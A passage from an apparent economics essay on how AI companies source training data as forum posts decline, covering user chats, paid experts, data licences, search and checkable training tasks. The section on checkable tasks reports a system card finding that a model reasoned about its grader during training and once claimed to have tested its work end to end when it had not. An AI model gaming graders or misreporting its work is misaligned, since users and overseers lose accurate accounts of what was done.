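| Private datasets from third parties | Yes | Yes |
| Machine-generated data | Yes, including from GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 | Yes, including from unreleased models |
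| Further sources | Work by experienced professionals | Printed texts, employees' use of internal models |

Both companies report more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest range on the form. Neither gives the share from forums or any other single source, so outsiders cannot tell from these summaries whether forum posts have become less important. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the form requires more detail about some sources than others, to protect trade secrets.

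### Conversations with users

Companies can also learn from users' conversations, a source of data that the selective response model leaves out. OpenAI may train on conversations in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex unless the user opts out. Google's terms are similar for its Gemini app, according to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms. Anthropic says it trains on chats and coding sessions if the user has agreed or has sent feedback.

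Withholding answers stops being profitable even if these conversations have only modest value as training data. In the three-round example with revenue equal to the square of the user share, staying silent in the first round is profitable only if an answered conversation is worth less than about a fifth of a forum post as training data. Conversations also have an advantage over posts in a competitive market, because rival companies cannot read them.

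The value of these conversations as training data probably varies with the subject. When a coding agent tries a fix and the program then runs, the record contains both the problem and a solution. When the chatbot has no information about a library, the record may contain only the question and a few failed attempts, because nobody present knows the answer. The user might return later with the fix, but she has little reason to. So conversations may be least useful on brand-new subjects, where the company most needs data. The company can still see what people are asking, which could help it decide what to pay experts to write about.

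### Paid experts

In the selective response model, all new data comes from the forum. OpenAI says that it and its suppliers also create data, and that experienced professionals helped it produce examples of real office work. Anthropic's system card describes workers who choose between answers, test safety and try to make the model misbehave. Choices between answers show which ones people prefer, but do not necessarily give the model facts it lacks.

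If a company can buy enough expert data before a topic becomes popular, silence loses most of its benefit. In the three-round example, when the company starts with no expert data, staying silent in the first round raises total welfare by 16 percent and squared revenue by 3 percent. When the company starts with one unit of expert data, the same silence raises total welfare by only 3 percent and lowers squared revenue by 19 percent.

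The calculation leaves out what the experts cost and assumes that their data is as useful as forum posts. Experts can write about the problems a company thinks to ask about, but a forum also collects problems nobody expected, from people whose programs have just stopped working.

### Licences with forums and publishers

In the selective response model, forum posts are free, but AI companies now pay for some of them. An essay by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, gives figures for Reddit and Stack Overflow. In early 2024, Reddit disclosed data licensing contracts worth $203 million, including one with Google worth $60 million a year. AI licensing brought it $35 million in the second quarter of 2025. Stack Overflow, which has agreements with OpenAI and Google, earned $115 million in the year to March 2025, up 17 percent, while its traffic fell by 40 percent.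 The Financial Times, the Associated Press and other publishers have also signed deals.

These sums show that human writing is valuable to AI companies, but not how much of that value comes from training. OpenAI says its partnerships may include the right to display a partner's content in its products or access to non-public archives, and that it does not seek partnerships just to get data that is already public. Techzine's *What does the drought at Stack Overflow teach us?* notes that Stack Overflow also sells businesses a private version of its service, so its revenue is not all licence income.

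Whether withholding answers makes sense for a company depends partly on how it pays for data. Under a flat annual fee, as in Google's deal with Reddit, extra posts cost the company nothing, but if it pays for each page its crawler reads, it also has to pay for the posts that its own refusals produce. Stack Overflow launched a pay-per-page system in February 2026 with Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic. By December 2025, more than 1,500 media organisations had endorsed Really Simple Licensing, a common standard that lets websites state their terms in a form crawlers can read, but no major AI company had signed up by early 2026.

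In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, Abbott and Marar argue that fears of data scarcity are overblown because developers can buy, license, collect or generate what they need. They mainly ask whether new companies can get enough data to compete with large ones. A market for existing data helps with that, but it does not supply solutions that nobody has written down. A forum could use licence fees to attract contributors who write new posts, but selling access to its archive is easier.

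### Search, documentation and code

Web search weakens the selective response model's assumption that a chatbot improves only when the company retrains it. Companies also add recent facts to the instructions a model receives with every conversation. For example, the instructions for Claude Opus 5, which Willison reproduces, include a notice about a suspension connected with export controls, because the suspension happened after the model's training data ends. They also tell the model to check for newer information when it can search.

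AI answers can be wrong even when they draw on web searches. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports that the AI company Oumi tested the AI answers Google shows above its search results. Across 4,326 searches, 85 percent of the answers were accurate in October, when Google used Gemini 2, and 91 percent in February, after it switched to Gemini 3. Because the model changed, the improvement shows progress in the whole system rather than in the pages it found.

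Searches also find material from outside forums. Anthropic's crawler, for example, collects technical documentation and open-source software, and both matter for a new library. The library's developers write the code and usually some documentation whether or not a chatbot answers users' questions, so this supply doesn't depend on the answering policy. In the model, this would mean starting with some data instead of none. But documentation mostly explains how a library should work, and people go to forums when the library doesn't work that way.

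Faster retraining has also shortened the gap between a model's knowledge cut-off and its release. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives Claude Opus 5's cut-off as May 2026, about two months before its release, compared with a gap of about five months for Claude Fable 5.

### Tasks that a computer can check

Companies can also train models on tasks where a program checks the result. The model tries a programming problem many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that pass the tests. To teach a model a new library, a company could install the library and let the model find out by trial which functions work, so no person would have to write a post about it. This weakens the theoretical model's most basic assumption, that accuracy on a new topic depends only on the amount of human data about it.

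OpenAI says it uses models to generate training examples where specialised data is scarce, and lists coding and reasoning among the uses. Its summary does not explain how it checks the results. Anthropic's system card reports that during training in coding environments with graders, the model often reasoned about how it would be graded, and did so more as training went on. A model that learns to satisfy the grader may not learn to solve the user's problem. In one example from the card, Claude said it had tested its work from end to end when it had not.

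Tests also cover only problems that someone can reproduce. A bug that appears on one kind of graphics card, or after a week of heavy use, may never occur in a training environment.

### Overall ability has kept rising

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long the tasks that a model completes half the time would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports lengths of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Meanwhile, Stack Overflow received fewer questions from January 2025 to July 2026 than in March 2014 alone.

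Models can therefore improve very quickly without many new questions on the largest programming forum. The lost posts may still have been useful, because companies used more computing power and better training methods over the same period, which could have outweighed a loss of data. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, and companies can generate their own practice problems for the many that have checkable answers.

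*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. A shortage of human posts could contribute to this gap, since open-ended questions depend more on what experienced people have written. But the gap is not evidence that models have become worse at anything, because it would also grow if models improved at both kinds of task and training worked better on the verifiable ones.

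### Obscure subjects and new ones

A lack of posts should do the most harm on subjects people have written little about, yet models have improved a great deal on obscure facts. In November 2025, even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones on AA-Omniscience, a test of such facts (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude 4.1 Opus, which then had the best net score, got 36 percent right. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 got 67 percent right. Models do almost equally well on the public and private questions, so they have probably not just memorised the published ones.

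The result of that comparison is good evidence that models have not lost rare knowledge, which is one of the things people mean by model collapse. However, it provides little evidence about whether models know new facts, such as how to use a library that came out last month, because obscure facts are not necessarily new. The questions date from 2025 or earlier, and a model could answer more of them by making better use of old text.

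The results on changed software functions in *LibEvoBench* and *When LLMs Lag Behind* are closer to the programmer's case and less encouraging. But models would probably lag on the newest software versions even if Stack Overflow were as busy as it was in 2014.

People who work with these tools disagree about how much models need fresh data. In Techzine's article, Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, says that models produce only "speculation and hallucinations" on problems nobody has solved before, and that people still need somewhere to discuss them. Carter Page of the software company Astronomer once saw a model repeat one of his Stack Overflow answers word for word, but he thinks newer systems can work out solutions themselves. Both could be right about different problems. A model with access to the code can often work out why a function fails, but it cannot deduce that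 a supplier changed a service without telling anyone.
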